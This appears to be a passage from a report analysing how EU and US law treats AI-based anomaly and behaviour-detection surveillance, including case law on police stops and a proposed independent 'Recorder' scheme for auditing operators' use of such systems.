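- Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack.
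- Nobody may use biometric data to sort people by race, religion, political opinion or similar traits.
- Nobody may infer the emotions of people at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Nobody may predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality.

None of the four bans covers a detector that flags unusual movement without identifying anyone. Supporters could even cite the recital (explanatory note) for the last ban, under which people should always be judged on their actual behaviour. A detector that scores what people do fits that principle better than one that scores where they live or whom they know, but judging a person takes more than a score for being unusual.

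The list of high-risk uses has no entry for behaviour detection either, but a system may fall under another entry depending on what it does with the picture. One entry covers emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data here include data about how a person moves. A detector that reports "person running" only describes a movement, and the recitals exclude the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements. If it reports "person about to attack" from the same skeleton data, it infers an intention and is probably high-risk. A supplier's choice of alert labels could therefore change the legal class of its software.

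Another entry covers police systems that profile people while detecting or investigating crimes. Under European data protection law, profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal aspects, which can include their behaviour and movements. A detector that tracks each person on the concourse and scores each track might meet this definition, but one that gives a single score to a patch of the image, whoever is in it, is harder to describe as evaluating a person. The text does not specify where the boundary lies, and the railway company might have different duties from the police even if both used the same software.

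The duties for high-risk systems would address many of the problems in earlier sections. Providers must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and recognise automation bias. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus, a set of changes that the EU institutions agreed that year, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. The duty to tell people that an emotion-recognition system is analysing them was not postponed and has applied since August 2026.

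A one-class detector that identifies nobody and infers nothing about intentions can fall outside both the bans and the high-risk duties of the AI Act. Data protection law and national laws on cameras still apply. In practice, the French requirement to name events in advance restricts open-ended detection more than anything in the AI Act. In Germany, the police law of Baden-Württemberg, under which Mannheim runs its system, allows automated analysis only to recognise patterns of behaviour that point to a criminal offence. A normality model would also be hard to reconcile with that condition, since it contains no information about offences.

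### Cameras and microphones in American law

The United States has no federal law on behaviour-detection software. The main limit on the authorities is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. It applies to a city transit agency but not to a private shopping centre.

Watching people in public is not usually a search, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of location records from a suspect's phone company. The records in that case covered 127 days and contained nearly 13,000 locations. The majority reasoned that such records reveal a person's family, religious and political life in a way that officers following him could not. It also said that it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras.

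Lower courts have had to decide how far this reasoning goes. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme in which aircraft photographed most of the city every second during daylight and the police kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared only as a dot, but the court noted that analysts could identify people from the places they visited. The same year, another appeals court allowed the police to point cameras at a suspect's house for about 18 months without a warrant. Though uneasy about the result, the court found that precedent required it.

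A one-class detector on a single camera records no journeys, so *Carpenter* hardly applies to it. That changes if a network links the same unnamed passenger from camera to camera and day to day, for instance by gait. The Baltimore ruling suggests that leaving out names and faces would not be enough to make such a system lawful. How long the network kept the tracks and how much of the city they covered would matter much more.

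Sound is subject to stricter rules than silent video, which the federal Wiretap Act does not cover. The Act makes it a crime to use a device to intercept a conversation that the speakers reasonably expect to be private, unless one of them consents or another exception applies. People shouting across a crowded concourse can hardly expect privacy, but people whispering in an empty corridor might. The Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication, so a detector that stores only one-second averages of energy, from which nobody could recover words, should comply. Keeping weeks of raw recordings for training carries much more legal risk.

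Some states go further. Massachusetts prohibits secretly recording a conversation unless everyone in it consents. In New Bedford, a gunshot detector's microphones recorded people arguing around the time of a fatal shooting, and in 2015 a state judge kept the recording out of the murder trial because it broke the wiretap law. Prosecutors in Oakland, California, though, had earlier been able to use a dying man's words picked up by the same kind of system. A clear sign at the station entrance would help with both laws, because it makes the recording less secret and the expectation of privacy less reasonable. It might also add to the chilling effect.

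### Can an anomaly score justify a stop?

Police in the United States may briefly stop a person if they have reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for an arrest. The rule comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop, looking into its window and returning to confer, about two dozen times in all. He suspected they were planning a robbery, stopped them and found guns. Each of the acts he had watched was lawful on its own, but the Supreme Court upheld the stop because he could point to specific facts that, together with reasonable inferences from them, justified it.

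Terry v. Ohio gives some support to one-class detection. The Court described the rule in terms of an officer who sees "unusual conduct", and a detector that analyses long trajectories might flag repeated pacing in front of one shop. But the Court also required that the conduct lead the officer reasonably to conclude that a crime may be under way. The detective drew that conclusion from decades of experience with shoplifters and pickpockets, whereas an anomaly score indicates only that the conduct is unusual.

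In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), two officers in El Paso stopped a man in an alley in an area known for drugs. One of them explained that the situation looked suspicious and that they had never seen him there before. The Supreme Court unanimously found this insufficient to justify the stop. An alert from a one-class detector provides very nearly the same information, that an observation differs from what was previously recorded there. Weeks of footage and a measure of how unusual the man was could give a city better evidence of his unusualness than an officer's impression, but they would add no evidence of crime.

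The Supreme Court has never attached a percentage to reasonable suspicion, though it has said that the standard is considerably lower than the more-likely-than-not test used in civil trials. The earlier worked example gave a precision of about 1 per cent. To reach 25 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from one normal window in 100 to about one in 3,200, which would leave 2.7 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones a day. Even then, a correct alert would only show that something was anomalous. If one in ten of those anomalies were a crime, 2.5 per cent of alerts would indicate a crime.

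No American appeals court appears to have ruled on a stop based on a one-class alert. The closest precedents concern ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunshots and sends the police their location. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), an officer in Peoria, Illinois, responded to an alert before dawn and stopped the only car he saw on the street. The federal appeals court upheld the stop, but it compared the alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that an alert alone would have been enough. It also relied on emergency calls reporting gunfire, the time of night, the car's distance from the shots, the empty road and the seriousness of the crime.

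The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a similar result in *State v. Nimmer* (2022). Officers arrived about a minute after an alert and found one man, who walked faster when he saw them and turned one side of his body away. The alert helped justify the stop because other facts connected him with it.

These rulings are more favourable than those a one-class system would be likely to receive. A gunshot alert indicates a probable crime at a place and time where witnesses or cartridge cases may confirm it, whereas an anomaly alert doesn't identify what happened. Even for gunshot alerts, confirmation is uncommon. Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1 per cent of cases. This doesn't show that the other alerts were false, because a gunman can leave without a trace. But an officer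 who stops somebody after an alert usually has no other evidence that a crime took place. The inspector general also found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for a stop. If courts accepted that reasoning for one-class detectors, a badly placed camera that raised many alerts could weaken the legal protection against stops for everyone who walks past it.

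In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's alert can provide probable cause if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests, although the defendant may challenge those tests. The Court preferred controlled tests to records from the street, where nobody learns about the drugs a dog missed. A police department could try to certify a detector in the same way with staged incidents, but the test would have to include harmless rare behaviour, such as praying or using a walking frame. A drug dog is also trained to find particular substances, which makes it closer to a known-event detector than to an anomaly detector.

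A score seldom leads straight to a stop, because an operator usually reviews the clip first. If the operator sees a man forcing a door, the officer can describe the forced door in court, and the alert needs no justification. Watching footage from a public camera requires no suspicion. American law would therefore probably let operators use the detector to choose what to watch, but give its alerts little weight as evidence. This would protect people from being stopped on a score alone, but it would offer no remedy to a passenger who is never stopped yet is watched far more often than others.

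### Proposals for oversight

Some American cities regulate surveillance technology before they buy it. Oakland's 2018 ordinance, for example, requires the city council to approve each system and a written policy on its use, after a public report on its impact, and to review the system every year. This process makes officials state a purpose in public, but it gives them less control over how staff use the system day to day.

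*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a scheme designed by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, for overseeing AI surveillance in streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. Each city would run its own AI behind a firewall controlled by an independent body, the Recorder. Before any result left the system, the operator would have to declare its purpose and the cameras and period it covers. The Recorder would check the declaration against the legal rules and enter its decision in a ledger that nobody could alter unnoticed. It would have no access to the footage or the results, so it couldn't monitor people itself.

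The Recorder can't verify whether a declaration is true. An operator might claim to be looking for a missing child and use the footage for something else. Fujii therefore adds unannounced audits, in which inspectors compare the declaration with what the system released. The ledger records who made the request, and that person could face administrative or criminal penalties and public disclosure.

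Fujii told Zorz that no single audit rate suits every case, but that the expected cost of misuse should exceed the expected gain. If inspectors audit a share a of the releases and always recognise a false declaration, the penalty S has to satisfy

a · S > B

where B is what the operator gains from one misuse. With 5 per cent of releases audited, the penalty has to be worth more than 20 times the gain. Inspectors would have a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20 misuses by the same person, so the scheme works better against habits than against a single act of curiosity. The formula also assumes that operators know the audit rate and calculate accordingly, which a jealous ex-partner may not do.

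Fujii acknowledges that bypassing the firewall leaves no entry in the ledger, that the Recorder may come under the influence of the bodies it oversees, and that the system would faithfully enforce a city's discriminatory rules. He suggests placing the Recorder in the judicial system or between the courts and the administration, but names no existing institution that could do the job.

The scheme relies on comparing a stated purpose, such as "searching for a missing child", with a rule. For a one-class detector, the truthful purpose of every alert would be "showing an operator something unusual", whatever the alert contained. The scheme also checks results as they leave the system, but an operator can watch somebody for an hour without releasing anything. Auditors of a one-class detector would have to examine the alerts themselves, including those that operators dismissed, and compare how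 often harmless people from different groups had triggered them.

An auditor would also need to know what the detector counted as normal on the day of an alert. A station that retrains its model every month changes what counts as normal each time, without anyone writing a new rule. If a passenger complains in June about an alert in March, the auditor needs the March model, its threshold and the original clip. Keeping these makes the system accountable, but it also means keeping personal data that privacy rules would have the station delete. One compromise would be a sealed archive that only the auditor could open, with a fixed date for destroying each model.

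Fujii also sets a demanding test of public consent. He counts people as accepting surveillance only if they say so, their reason is that they have benefited or suffered no harm, and they have not changed their routes, their search for information, what they say or the gatherings they attend. People who agree because the cameras are unavoidable are resigned and do not count. His own earlier experiment, which put 11 cameras on streetlight poles after notifying all 2,218 households in the area, would not pass. Residents gave favourable opinions, but nobody measured whether they behaved differently. He proposes anonymous surveys to find out, and expects little avoidance if the use of information is properly controlled. Surveys alone may miss some avoidance, as the experiment with watched students suggested.
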